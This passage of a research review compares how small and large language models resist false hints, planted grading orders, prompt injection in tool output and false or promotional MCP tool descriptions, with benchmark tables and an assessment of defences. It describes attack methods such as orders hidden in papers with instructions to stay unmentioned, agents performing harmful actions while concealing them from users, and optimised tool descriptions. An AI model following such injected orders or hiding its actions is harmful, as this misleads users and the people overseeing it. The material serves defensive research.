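| Phi-3 medium | 76% | 41% | 46% | 98% | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 25% | 58% | 99% | 16% |
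| Mixtral 8x22B | 68% | 35% | 49% | 99% | 16% |

In each family, the larger model lost a smaller share of its accuracy. The difference is 50 points for Llama but only about 10 for Mistral. The Mistral pair is also the least controlled comparison, because Mistral 7B is a dense model and Mixtral 8x22B is a mixture of experts.

Part of the difference between the models could reflect how many questions each could answer without a hint. SciQ, a set of science questions, helps separate that ability from resistance to false hints, because both Llama models got 97% of its questions right without a hint. With a false hint, the 8B model fell to 79% and the 70B model only to 93%. The smaller model therefore got many questions wrong that it could evidently answer without the hint. Its confidence in those answers may have been lower to begin with, which accuracy alone doesn't measure.

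A larger model might also resist false hints because it pays little attention to anything added to a question. Samsami and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they gave the models true hints. Every model then scored close to 100% on MMLU, and the 70B Llama gained 17 points, so it was using hints on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Second, they told the models to choose a wrong answer, so lower accuracy meant that a model followed the instruction more often. Accuracy fell from 82% to 18% for the 70B Llama, but only from 68% to 43% for the 8B.

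Larger models did not always follow this instruction better. Both Gemma models largely failed to follow it, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, the 70B Llama followed it less than the 8B did. But the results with true hints are enough to rule out a general tendency to ignore the prompt.

The larger models might also have memorised the test. When the researchers removed the questions and left only the answer options, seven of the eight models still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. DCLM-7B did too, even though its training data contained none of MMLU, so a high score doesn't require memorisation. As the researchers cut more of each question, DCLM-7B's accuracy declined much like that of a Llama 8B they had deliberately trained on the test. They conclude that the options themselves contain strong clues to the answers, and that memorisation is unlikely to explain the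 resistance, though they can't exclude some contribution.

The hints in the main experiment were bare assertions, less subtle than a plausible tool description. In one example worked by hand, the researchers gave both Llama models a hint that combined a true statement about one stage of a sorting algorithm with a false conclusion about the whole algorithm. Both models had answered correctly without the hint, but the 8B model then adopted the false conclusion and wrote a justification for it, while the 70B model worked through both stages and kept the right answer. This is a single case, but its hint resembles a misleading tool description more closely than the bare assertions do.

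### Hidden orders in graded papers

Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in the Wharton School report *This is an Excellent Paper*, asked models to grade papers from 0 to 10 on a fixed set of criteria. They hid an order to award full marks in some of the papers. Any model that can grade a paper can give it a 10, so lack of ability wouldn't stop a small model from following the order.

The models graded 72 student essays and 72 longer research papers. Each model graded every text ten times without an order and ten times in each of six versions with one, for a total of about 40,000 trials. The order was either one sentence or a long paragraph, and it appeared at the beginning, middle or end of the text.

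GPT-4o mini's scores rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average. Three newer and more capable models, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, rose by about 2.6 points between them. But GPT-4o mini dates from 2024 and is older as well as smaller. The study can't separate the effects of size and age, and it includes no small model from the newer generation.

The newer models also differed from one another. Claude Opus 4.5's scores hardly changed in any version of the test. GPT-5.2, which the researchers ran with little or no reasoning, showed some statistically detectable effects, but all were too small to matter for a grade. On the research papers, however, an order at the beginning or in the middle raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores by more than 10 points, while an order at the end had no effect. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, was most affected by a long order at the end. Testing the order in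 only one position could have made either of these last two models look much safer than it is.

Long orders worked more than twice as well as short ones in the newer models, and up to six times as well in GPT-4o mini. But the long version also included a claim of authority over all earlier instructions and listed every criterion, so the experiment doesn't show that length alone makes an order more effective. The result is still a reason to be wary of tool descriptions that explain at length why an extra step is necessary.

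Models rarely reported the planted order, even when they resisted it. The newer models mentioned it in only 1.4% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted best, did so in 0.1%. GPT-4o mini never mentioned it. The newer models mentioned the short order more often than the long one (2.3% against 0.6%), but the long one ended with an instruction not to mention it, which may explain some of the difference. The grades alone don't show how often a model recognised the attack.

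### Small and large models from one maker

Comparing models from the same maker and generation removes some of these confusions. For closed models, the comparison has to use the tiers that companies sell. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, which Willison quotes, GPT-5.6 comes in "three model sizes", with output prices of $6 per million tokens for Luna, $15 for Terra and $30 for Sol.

Several tests cover sibling models of this kind. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results from the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model. The results come from a benchmark that Anthropic developed with the security company Gray Swan and two government institutes. According to the technology site TechFeed, the benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 coding, tool-use and screen-operating scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6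 System Card* (2026) reports tests with attacks in tool output. In August, OpenAI added results for attacks written by GPT-Red, a model it trains to find successful injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives those figures.

The oldest results in the table come from a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models.

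| Models and test | Delivery channel | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | content met during coding, tool and screen tasks | Luna 43.9% | Terra 30.4% | Sol 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6, known attacks on search and function calling | tool output | Luna 10.3% | Terra 5.4% | Sol 9.0% |
| GPT-5.6, GPT-Red | tool output and other outside content | Luna 2.94% | Terra 3.32% | Sol 3.77% |
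| Claude 5, Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | content met during coding, tool and screen tasks | Sonnet 5.9% | Opus 2.0% | Mythos 2.6% |
| Claude 5, browser test, safeguards off, reasoning on | web content | Sonnet 0.93% | Opus 3.70% | Mythos 29.7% |
| Claude 4.5, public competition | tool output, files, web pages | Haiku 1.3% | Sonnet 1.0% | Opus 0.5% |

(The figures are attack success rates. OpenAI scores its known attacks by robustness, and the table gives the shortfall from a perfect score.)

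The three GPT-5.6 models rank in a different order on each of three tests. The largest does best on the Gray Swan benchmark, the middle one on OpenAI's known attacks, and the smallest against GPT-Red. OpenAI also tested known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services, but all three models scored 0.999 or better, so that test is too easy to rank them.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to improve GPT-5.6's defences, which may explain why Luna does best in that row. If this training made all three models accept the attacks' orders at a similarly low rate, the remaining difference would depend on how well each model carries out the orders it accepts, and Sol, the most capable, would do that best. OpenAI gives no breakdown that would test this, and the gaps in that row are all under one point.

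Part of the wide spread on the Gray Swan benchmark comes from counting a success if any of 15 attempts works. A single attempt against Sol succeeds 3.1% of the time, close to the GPT-Red figure. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time (1 − 0.969¹⁵). The actual figure is 20.0%, so the successes must be concentrated in certain scenarios or attacks. A 15-attempt rate is a reasonable measure of the risk from a persistent attacker, but it isn't directly comparable to a single-attempt rate.

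The ranking of the Claude 5 models also changes between tests. Opus 5 does better than the lower-tier Sonnet 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, but Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as its strongest model in the browser test without safeguards, where attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in nearly a third of cases. Generation matters at least as much as tier in that test. With reasoning on, the attack success rate was 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.70% for Opus 5. Turning reasoning off lowered the rate for Opus 4.8 to 17.8% but raised it slightly for Opus 5, to 4.30%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that browser attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software, so customers using that software don't face the rates in the table.

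The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.8 worked on code instead of web pages, single attempts succeeded 7.03% of the time without safeguards, less than a quarter of the browser rate.

Only the Claude 4.5 models improve steadily from the lowest tier to the highest, and even this comparison is flawed because Haiku ran with reasoning on while Sonnet and Opus ran with it off. To succeed, an attack in the competition usually had to make the model perform the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply. Of the attacks that achieved the action, 41.9% also stayed hidden with Haiku, 37.1% with Sonnet and 23.7% with Opus. Dividing the success rates by these shares suggests that Haiku performed the harmful action in roughly 3% of attempts and Opus in roughly 2%. These are only estimates, since some scenarios checked just one of the two conditions,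 but they imply that much of Opus's advantage lies in what it told the user afterwards rather than in whether it performed the action.

Across all 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between attack success rates and models' scores on a hard science test (a correlation of −0.31, which could easily be due to chance). They consider a model's family and training recipe more important. For example, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was harder to attack than Nova 1 Premier, the top model of the previous generation.

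In tests run outside the companies, larger models sometimes resist attacks better than smaller ones and sometimes worse. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions for agents, GPT-5 fell for 26.3% of the attacks and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano for 8.4%. Refusals don't explain Nano's lower rate, because no model openly refused more than 1.0% of the time. Nano may have ignored the instructions or failed to carry them out. *RIPA* (2026) inserted hostile text into the sensor data of robots controlled by language models. Llama 3.3 70B followed every variant of the attack in all 100 runs, while the older Llama 3 8B always resisted a blunt order to override its instructions. The 8B model gave way completely when the order imitated the prompt's formatting, so it seems to have recognised a familiar wording more than an unwanted action. Because *RIPA* tests only one model per size class,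 it concludes only that size does not guarantee resistance.

The strongest evidence that small models are more vulnerable comes from *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), which put 94 hostile prompts directly to ten models. Qwen3 failed on 71.3% of them at 1.7 billion parameters, Gemma 3 on 62.8% at 1 billion, and Llama 3.2 on 30.9% at 1 billion. All six models with 3 billion parameters or more failed on none, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3 at 4 billion, Llama 3.2 at 3 billion, and a Mistral 7B. There may well be a real threshold between 1 and 4 billion parameters, but the zeros are hard to believe, because a Mistral 7B failed 83.8% of the time in *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which placed the attacks in documents. The prompts in the ten-model test came from public sources and were perhaps too familiar, or the scoring was perhaps too lenient, to challenge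 any but the smallest models.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* reports a decline from 84–90% for three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. The decline can't be attributed to size, because these models come from five makers and span about two years of safety training.

All six tests in the table place the attack in material the agent reads while it works, not in a tool's description. In the competition, the attackers could not see the full tool definitions. GPT-5 treated the two channels so differently in MCP Security Bench that a company's figures for tool output are a poor guide to how its small and large models rank when the description itself is misleading. Measuring that ranking requires separate tests on tool metadata.

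### Where knowledge runs out

*Too Big to Fool* looks more relevant to false descriptions than the injection tests do, because a model could in principle check a false hint, like a false description, against what it knows. But the advantage of the larger models shrinks when they don't know the answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 70B Llama got 42% right without a hint and 3% with a false one. On the mathematics questions of MathQA, it fell from 40% to zero. Guessing would have given 25% on GPQA and about 20% on MathQA, so the model was following the false hint almost every time.

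It is hard to call this gullible, since it is sensible for someone who can't solve a problem to accept the answer they are given if they have no reason to suspect a trick. A false hint fairly tests resistance only on questions where the model has knowledge or reasoning of its own that contradicts the hint.

On LogiQA 2, a question set that tests logical reasoning more than knowledge, the larger model in each of the four families lost a greater share of its accuracy when given a false hint. For Llama, the relative drop was 47% at 8 billion parameters and 55% at 70 billion. The paper's general claim that larger models are more resistant holds for averages over all the question sets but not for this one, and its discussion doesn't address this exception. This result is a reason not to assume that a larger model will use reasoning to reject a false premise when it can't remember the right answer.

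A larger model has no advantage over a smaller one in spotting a false description of an unfamiliar private tool before calling it. Suppose a company has an internal tool named list_invoices that is described as returning only approved invoices, but its code also returns drafts. No public text describes what this tool does, so a model with a trillion parameters has learned no more about it than a model with one billion. The tool's name fits its description, its input parameters look normal, and the described behavior is what a user would want, so neither model has a contradiction to notice.

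If the same description told the model to send each invoice to an outside address, that order would conflict with the user's request, which is in the context and takes no outside knowledge to understand. A larger model could have a real advantage in noticing this conflict, provided it compares the two. But the model has no evidence against the false claim about approved invoices until it sees the tool's output, and then only if the tool labels its drafts as drafts.

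## False and exaggerated claims about what a tool does

The list_invoices tool, which was described as returning only approved invoices but also returned drafts, was an invented example, but many real tools have the same fault. Often a developer causes it by accident, by changing the code without updating the description or by describing a feature that nobody finished. These descriptions mislead a model as much as deliberately false ones would.

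### How often descriptions and code disagree

The most detailed count dates from June 2026. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 public MCP servers written in Python. They call a mismatch *description-code inconsistency*, and a tool has one if either of these holds:

```
claimed function ≠ actual function
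the code has an effect that the description does not disclose
```

"Description" here means all of a tool's metadata, including its name and inputs. The definition covers seven types of mismatch, which the table illustrates with a weather tool. All the examples are invented except the exchange-rate tool, which is a real case.

| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed function | The description promises something the code can't do | Promises forecasts, returns only current conditions |
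| Undeclared function | The code does more than the description says | Also looks up air quality |
| Misclaimed function | The code does a different task | Promises weather, returns exchange rates |
| Ambiguous function | The description is too vague to show what the tool does | "Handles weather data" |
| Undeclared resource use | The code uses far more computing or storage than expected | Downloads data for the whole world first |
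| Undeclared change | The code changes something that lasts | Rewrites the user's saved home city |
| Undeclared data transfer | The code sends sensitive data elsewhere | Sends the user's location to an advertiser |

Checking thousands of tools by hand would take too long, so Shi and colleagues built a detector, DCIChecker. It collects the code behind each tool, following calls to the project's own helper functions up to three levels deep, and lists sensitive operations such as web requests. It then prompts Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice with the description and the code, once to judge whether they are consistent and once to judge whether they are inconsistent. If the answers differ, even if only about the type of mismatch, DCIChecker uses a third prompt to weigh the two arguments and decide.

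The procedure uses two questions because the wording greatly affects how many tools are flagged. People checked 400 tools by hand and found 197 inconsistent. The published rates imply that the first question alone flagged 97 of the 400 and the second alone flagged 250. The full procedure flagged 200. A survey that relied on a single question could therefore report about half the actual number of mismatches, or about a quarter too many.

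Of the 19,200 tools, 2,170 had no description. The detector flagged 1,907 of the remaining 17,030, or 11.2%. (The 9.93% in the paper's abstract is the same count divided by all 19,200.) Thirty-five percent of the servers had at least one inconsistent tool.

The hand check covered 200 flagged tools and 200 unflagged ones. Eight of the flagged tools were consistent, and five of the unflagged ones were inconsistent. From this, Shi and colleagues report that 96% of the detector's alarms are correct and that it catches 97% of inconsistent tools. The 97% is probably too high for the whole survey. Half of the tools in the hand check were flagged, but nearly nine in ten in the survey were not, so missed tools make up a larger share of the inconsistent ones there. If 2.5% of the survey's 15,123 unflagged tools were also inconsistent, the detector missed about 380 and caught only about 83%. The true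 share of inconsistent tools would then be nearer 13% than 11%, though the hand check found so few errors that anything between 11% and 16% is plausible.

Three-quarters of the mismatches concerned what the tool does, and the rest were undeclared effects. Overclaiming was the most common type, accounting for 35.4% of mismatches, or about 675 tools (4% of those with a description). The mismatches also include vague descriptions, which are unhelpful but not false, so fewer than 11% of tools have descriptions that contain false claims.

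Some of the real cases concern safety. One tool for trading on an exchange is described as requiring the user to approve each order, but its code submits orders directly. Another is described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploads them to an outside service. A third is supposed to just repeat a message, but it also adds a secret key from the server to its reply. A model deciding whether to check with the user first would rely on the kind of claim that is false in the first two cases.

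Mismatches also cluster, with 60% of all cases coming from the 183 servers (about 8%) that had three or more inconsistent tools. Mismatches within a server tended to be of the same type, which Shi and colleagues think may come from shared templates and habits. Existing security scanners miss most of them. Of the 197 confirmed cases, Snyk's Agent Scan flagged 50 and MCP-Shield flagged 21. Both scanners look for attacks and unsafe code, and a tool with an honest mistake in its description often contains neither.

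### Why other surveys give different numbers

In *Don't believe everything you read*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 10,240 MCP servers in 36 categories and found substantial mismatches in about 13% of them. The comparable figure from Shi and colleagues is 35%, which is also a share of servers, rather than the 11.2% above.

Much of the gap probably arises because the two teams were looking for different problems. Li and colleagues focus on code behaviour that the description omits, such as privileged operations and unauthorised payments. Shi and colleagues rebuilt Li and colleagues' method from its published account, because they could not find a runnable version, and tested it on their own cases. It found 38 of 40 artificial examples of undeclared data transfer, but only 11 of 40 overclaims and 3 of 40 vague descriptions. It found 90 of the 197 real cases. The rebuilt copy may be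 worse than the original, and the tests used Shi and colleagues' definitions. But the pattern fits Li and colleagues' aims, and it suggests that the 13% figure leaves out many tools with exaggerated descriptions.

A third survey, *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), covered 10,831 servers and sorted the faults into 18 types. The most common fault that could make a description false was misstating what a parameter means, with 3,449 cases. There were 572 cases of describing behaviour that does not exist and 931 of leaving behaviour out of the description. These counts are hard to turn into percentages because the paper sometimes treats them as numbers of servers and sometimes as numbers of tools.

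The labels came from GPT-4o-mini, which was asked to find mismatches between a description and its code. It is an older and smaller model than the one in DCIChecker. When Shi and colleagues used a similar prompt on its own, more than a fifth of the mismatches it flagged were false alarms, so the count of 3,449 could also be too high. Still, descriptions are likely to misstate what some parameters mean in practice, and a survey focused mainly on what tools do can easily miss these errors. If a weather tool's description specifies a city name but its code expects a postcode, the model can pick the right tool and still get the wrong answer.

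### Missing documentation and model size

An ideal test of whether bad descriptions hurt small models more would falsify the documentation of working tools and compare models of several sizes. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, but they removed information rather than falsifying it. They took 212 tasks involving 551 tools from ToolBench, a collection of real online services, and had GPT-4 write full documentation for each tool. They then deleted the description of what the tool does, the explanations of its parameters, or both.

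All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are of historical interest. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Model | Full documentation | No parameter descriptions | No function description | Neither | Loss without either (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.9% | 63.1% | 62.8% | 62.4% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.5% | 62.1% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.8% | 60.3% | 60.8% | 57.9% | 5.9 |
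| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.1% | 47.1% | 47.6% | 46.3% | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% | 56.9% | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.4% | 48.7% | 52.9% | 45.6% | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.3% | 61.1% | 62.6% | 58.3% | 5.0 |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 55.6% | 50.2% | 52.2% | 49.3% | 6.3 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 63.2% | 57.1% | 61.8% | 58.1% | 5.1 |

The loss in the last column hardly depends on model size. The larger Llama and InternLM models lost about a point less than the smaller ones, and the larger Qwen model lost slightly more. When only the parameter descriptions were missing, the larger model lost more points in two of the three families. One task is worth about half a point, so most of these differences amount to a few tasks. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher without the function descriptions than with them, which suggests how much chance affects the scores.

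In all three model families, the larger model without any documentation completed more tasks than the smaller one with full documentation. At least on tasks like these, switching to a smaller model may therefore reduce the number of completed tasks more than deleting the tool descriptions would.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that incomplete documentation hurts open models more than proprietary ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini fit this pattern, but it hurt GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is also proprietary, as much as the open models. Age and general ability could explain the difference just as well as openness does.

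The losses are small given that the experiment removed nearly everything written about the tools. Xiong and colleagues point out that models can often guess what a tool does from its name and parameter names. A false description is a different problem because it gives the model wrong information rather than none. Still, the result shows that models have other evidence about many tools, which they could in principle use to doubt a description. The experiment scored only whether the model completed the task, so it can't show whether missing documentation caused wrong choices of tool, wrong parameters or both.

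### One sentence of praise

Exaggeration matters most when several tools can do the same job, because the model then chooses among them based on their descriptions. Clear writing alone has a large effect. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini choose among equivalent servers, it picked the one whose description met their standard for good documentation 72% of the time, compared with 20% for an even split. In a separate test, accurate descriptions were chosen 8.8 percentage points more often than inaccurate ones.

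The model never saw the code, so it could not distinguish accurate descriptions from false ones. The test requests were based on what the servers really do, so accurate descriptions naturally matched them better. A false description that promised what the user wanted could have the same advantage, so the result does not show that the model favors accuracy itself.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of a tool description's wording in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (later retitled *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*). They took requests from a public benchmark that each need one tool, and offered the model two copies of that tool. The copies had the same function and inputs, but one had an edited description. The researchers counted how often the model called each copy correctly.

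Faghih and colleagues ran every request twice, once with each copy of the tool listed first, because position affects which tool a model chooses. With two identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5 7B used the first in 76.7% and never used the second. The names of the copies also ended in different digits, which can affect the choice. But when one description was edited in a way that should not matter much, such as giving it a more formal tone, models used the two copies almost equally often, so the comparison seems fair.

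In the main test with these two models, the edited copy got the following multiple of the original's use.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the most effective tool | 4.41 | 3.19 |
| Request to be called whenever possible | 3.02 | 1.96 |
| Both together | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| Claim of active maintenance | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| Added usage example | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Association with a well-known company | 1.17–1.44 | 0.96–1.06 |
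| Recommendation by a well-known person | 1.09–1.42 | 0.95–1.02 |
| Large number of users or supporters | 1.11–1.29 | 0.98–1.02 |
| Longer text | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| Formal or casual tone | 1.09–1.11 | 0.95–0.98 |
| Added translation | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| Six edits combined | 12.19 | 11.22 |

In the best-known result, a tool with one sentence added to its description was used more than seven times as often as an otherwise identical tool. That sentence both claimed the tool was superior and asked the model to call it. The claim alone multiplied use by 4.41 for GPT-4.1 and 3.19 for Qwen, which is a fairer measure of the effect of exaggeration.

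Most of the other edits had less effect on the smaller Qwen than on GPT-4.1. Company names, celebrity recommendations and user numbers had almost no effect on Qwen. This could be because it gives little weight to such details, or because the two companies trained their models on different material. A bare claim of superiority readily influenced Qwen, so these results don't show that it rejected the other claims as worthless.

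### Do small models believe it more?

Faghih and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten models and a larger set of requests, so the figures for GPT-4.1 and Qwen differ a little here. Each cell shows how often the model correctly used the edited copy and the original. The two percentages can add up to more than 100% because a model may call both.

| Model | Superiority claim with request | Active maintenance | Trusted by OpenAI | Six edits combined |
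|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.5% / 10.6% | 87.7% / 20.6% | 61.6% / 48.0% | 78.1% / 9.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.3% / 14.1% | 68.6% / 35.2% | 56.7% / 48.4% | 40.2% / 46.0% |
| o4-mini | 87.2% / 0.0% | 83.8% / 1.7% | 76.0% / 8.8% | 45.4% / 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.5% / 4.4% | 68.5% / 19.2% | 45.4% / 42.6% | 78.6% / 5.4% |
| Hammer2.1 7B | 88.3% / 2.3% | 61.8% / 35.0% | 67.5% / 31.5% | 63.0% / 22.7% |
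| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.9% / 2.4% | 61.3% / 28.6% | 54.0% / 37.8% | 27.4% / 3.3% |
| BitAgent 8B | 82.4% / 5.1% | 46.7% / 41.6% | 46.4% / 44.5% | 60.7% / 9.8% |
| watt-tool 8B | 83.4% / 4.3% | 46.9% / 40.7% | 46.3% / 44.2% | 60.0% / 9.7% |
| xLAM-2 8B | 75.5% / 11.4% | 51.1% / 42.5% | 55.5% / 46.5% | 59.4% / 21.2% |
| ToolACE-2 8B | 65.1% / 18.9% | 41.3% / 40.5% | 41.4% / 41.6% | 49.7% / 17.1% |

The seven open models all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of the other three, so the study can't show how the effect changes with size. Models of similar size differed widely, though. In the first column, ToolACE-2 used the edited copy 3.4 times as often as the original, while Hammer2.1 used it about 38 times as often. GPT-4.1, at 8.3 times, lies between them. A comparison of one small model with one large one could therefore find the small model more or less affected,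 depending on which small model the researcher picked.

GPT-4o-mini was less affected than GPT-4.1 in every column. It is presumably the smaller model, but it is also from an earlier generation, so this is weak evidence about size. Of the three models, o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, was the most easily swayed. It never used the plain copy correctly when the edited copy claimed to be superior, and a mention of OpenAI made it prefer the edited copy by almost nine to one. Faghih and colleagues hypothesize that reasoning may strengthen such preferences.

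Adding more praise doesn't always make a tool description more effective. The combined edit, which added five other changes to the strong sentence from the first column, worked much less well on o4-mini than that sentence alone. GPT-4o-mini used the original slightly more often than the edited copy, and for Llama 3.1 8B, correct use of either copy became rare. The longer text may have caused bad calls or drawn attention away from the strong claim, but the results don't show which.

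The two copies worked equally well, so these choices didn't change the answer the user got, and GPT-4.1 gave a correct call in about 80% of cases with nearly every edit. When nothing else separates two tools, it is reasonable to use the one described as better. A fair test of gullibility would check whether a model still believes the claim when the praised tool is worse and something in the context shows it. Comparing equally good tools instead measures how easily a provider can win business, which is a serious matter for competing toolmakers but less informative about harm to users.

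### Descriptions tuned to win

A provider can test which wording leads agents to choose its tool. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly revise a tool's name and description, using data on how often agents chose the tool. They covered ten tasks, such as weather forecasts and email checks, with five real services for each, so an even split would give each service 20% of the selections.

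Sneh and colleagues also tested two defences. The first was *paraphrasing*, in which the agent's own model rewrote all five descriptions in neutral language before choosing a tool. They tested it against the original attack and against one they had tuned with the defence in place. For comparison, they added a fixed passage of praise to every target tool's description, similar to the combined edit above but without the lengthening and the example. The table shows how often the agent chose the target.

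| Model | No change | Tuned text | Tuned, then paraphrased | Tuned against paraphrasing | Fixed praise | Fixed praise, then paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.1% | 81.6% | 48.6% | 59.7% | 68.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 18.9% | 73.6% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 32.7% | 44.8% | 89.4% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.8% | 48.6% | 30.1% | 37.5% | 56.1% | 21.3% |
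| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 61.2% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 33.9% | 27.2% | 34.4% | 38.1% | 20.4% |

The headline figure of 81% applies only to DeepSeek. The two smallest open models were the least affected by tuned text, but each model was tested on text it had written itself, and weak models may write less persuasive text. Consistent with this, texts by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 worked less well on other models than texts by the newer models did.

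The fixed passage avoids this problem because every model saw the same words. Llama was again the least affected, and Qwen was less affected than GPT-OSS 20B, DeepSeek and Grok 3 Mini, so in this experiment at least, the smallest models were not the easiest to persuade. A failure to call tools does not explain Llama's result, because the model picked one of the five services in 99% of requests. That share is five times the average in the first column, since each service was the target in turn.

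Llama resisted praise in this study but not in the one by Faghih and colleagues. Given two copies of a tool there, it correctly used the praised one in 84.9% of cases and the plain one in 2.4%. Here, the service described with a longer passage that opened with the same sentence was chosen only 38.1% of the time. One likely reason is that the five services had different names and inputs, so the model could choose based on something other than praise. The rest of the passage may also have weakened the sentence's effect, as the combined edit did. A ranking of models by how easily praise sways them may therefore hold only for the tools and text tested.

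Paraphrasing worked well against the fixed passage but less well against tuned text. It removed 62% of the tuned text's gain for Gemini, 54% for DeepSeek and only 19% for GPT-OSS. For the two smallest models, an attacker who prepared for the defence regained all the lost advantage. These models did their own paraphrasing and may have done it badly. The defence also leaves the tool's name unchanged, and Sneh and colleagues found that names alone strongly influence selection. Two otherwise identical tools whose names ended in 1 and 2 could have very different selection rates.

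The second defence was *perplexity filtering*. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and a filter can reject tools whose descriptions score unusually high. This catches attacks made of odd strings of characters. Tuned descriptions are fluent prose, though, and when Sneh and colleagues scored them with GPT-2, an old and small model, their perplexity was on average lower than that of the honest ones, and the two ranges overlapped almost completely. The experiment showed that a simple threshold doesn't work, although the abstract lists perplexity filtering among the defences that reduce bias.

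Sneh and colleagues found that tuned descriptions were usually much longer than honest ones, and that length and perplexity together separated the two groups fairly well. They suggested a filter based on both measures but did not build one. A provider who knew about the filter could try to evade it by writing shorter descriptions.

*MCPXKIT* (2025) similarly reports that descriptions claiming a tool was the best option succeeded in more than 70% of attempts. The newest attack, described in *Spoofing the Toolbox* (October 2026), also removes this telltale praise. It starts with a variant of an honest description and refines it with feedback from a stand-in agent. Its success rate was as high as 92.13%, and people in a user study could not tell its descriptions from honest ones. If people find nothing suspicious in the wording, neutral rewriting is unlikely to remove what makes it work.

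Both defences examine only the text, so they can make a claim sound more modest or block a strange one, but they can't show whether it is true. Faghih and colleagues therefore argue that agents need information about how tools behaved in earlier use, collected by a trusted third party or agreed among many agents. Shi and colleagues propose that tool marketplaces check descriptions against code before publishing them. Either approach would give small and large models the same evidence.

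### What shows before the call and after it

Before calling a tool, a model can check the tool's description only against the rest of its context. The exchange-rate tool is an unusually easy case. It is described as returning weather by city, but its function is named for exchange rates and takes two currency codes. If the server shows the model that name and those inputs, the conflict is obvious.

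Most false descriptions are harder to detect. Shi and colleagues describe a weather tool that returns the correct weather but also saves the city in the user's history and reports the request to an analytics service. The tool's name, inputs, description and output are all consistent, so a model of any size could call it many times without getting any evidence of the other two actions.

Some mismatches are obvious from the output, such as an exchange rate returned in place of a forecast. Others are harder to spot. If a tool is described as searching local and cloud files but searches only the local ones, it returns an ordinary list, and only someone who knows that a file is missing would notice. An accurate error message would help in such cases, but a tool won't normally produce one if its code doesn't check what it did against its description.

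Even a visible misfit helps only if the model treats it as a reason for doubt. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, a small experiment from August 2026, suggests that current models tend to trust a tool's output. Claude Opus 5 worked on an artificial assignment task in which some trials contained a false code. In the first of three studies, it adopted the code in 14 of 24 trials when the code came in a tool result, in 15 of 24 when the result carried an annotation, and in none of the 22 scorable trials when the same claim came from an earlier assistant message.

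This need not conflict with the finding that models trained for tool use rarely follow orders in tool outputs, because following an order means doing something new, while tools are supposed to return things like codes and temperatures. The experiment used a false result and not a false description, so it is only indirect evidence of what a model does when a tool's result contradicts its description. A model that trusts the result may correct its answer to the user and still believe the description the next time it needs a tool.

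Xiong and colleagues provide some evidence on recovery, again with models from 2024 or earlier. They interrupted an agent partway through a task, inserted a faulty tool call, and let the agent continue. The call used the wrong tool, left a parameter empty, used a wrong parameter name or gave a wrong value. The table shows how many percentage points the fault took off the task completion rate, calculated from the published rates.

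| Model | Wrong tool | Empty parameter | Wrong parameter name | Wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.7 | 5.3 | 8.4 | 13.6 |
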